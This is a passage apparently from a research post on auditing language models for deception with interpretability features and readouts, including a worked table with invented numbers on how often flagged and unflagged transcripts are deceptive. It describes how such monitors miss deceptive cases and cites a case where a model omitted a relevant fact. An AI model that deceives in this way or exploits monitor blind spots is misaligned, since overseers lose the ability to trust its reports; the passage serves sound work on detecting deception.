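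The more modest label would also lead to a better monitor. The monitor could flag answers in which the feature is active but the model doesn't mention any conflict. It would then ignore honest reports of a faulty tool, all of which would set off an alarm based on the feature alone. It might also catch a case like the published one, where Opus 4.6 didn't mention 492. It would still flag role-play, so someone would have to check whether the user had asked for it.

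The same audit would work for readouts if the auditor replaced "the feature is active" with "the readout refers to deception". A grader should judge the readouts without seeing the conversations, because someone who has just read about a spy is more likely to find deception in a vague description.

### Deciding with an unreliable label

An auditor can act on a label before knowing exactly what it means, but should treat a flag differently from the absence of one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model deceives someone in 100 of 1,000 test transcripts. Readouts refer to deception in 60 of those 100 and in 45 of the 900 honest transcripts.

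| | Readout refers to deception | No reference to deception | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Honest | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 105 | 895 | 1,000 |

About 57% of the flagged transcripts are deceptive, compared with 10% of all transcripts. A flag is therefore more than enough reason to investigate, but not enough to accuse the model of deception in a particular case. Among unflagged transcripts, the rate is still 4.5%. An auditor who approved the model after reading only the flagged transcripts would have missed 40 deceptions.
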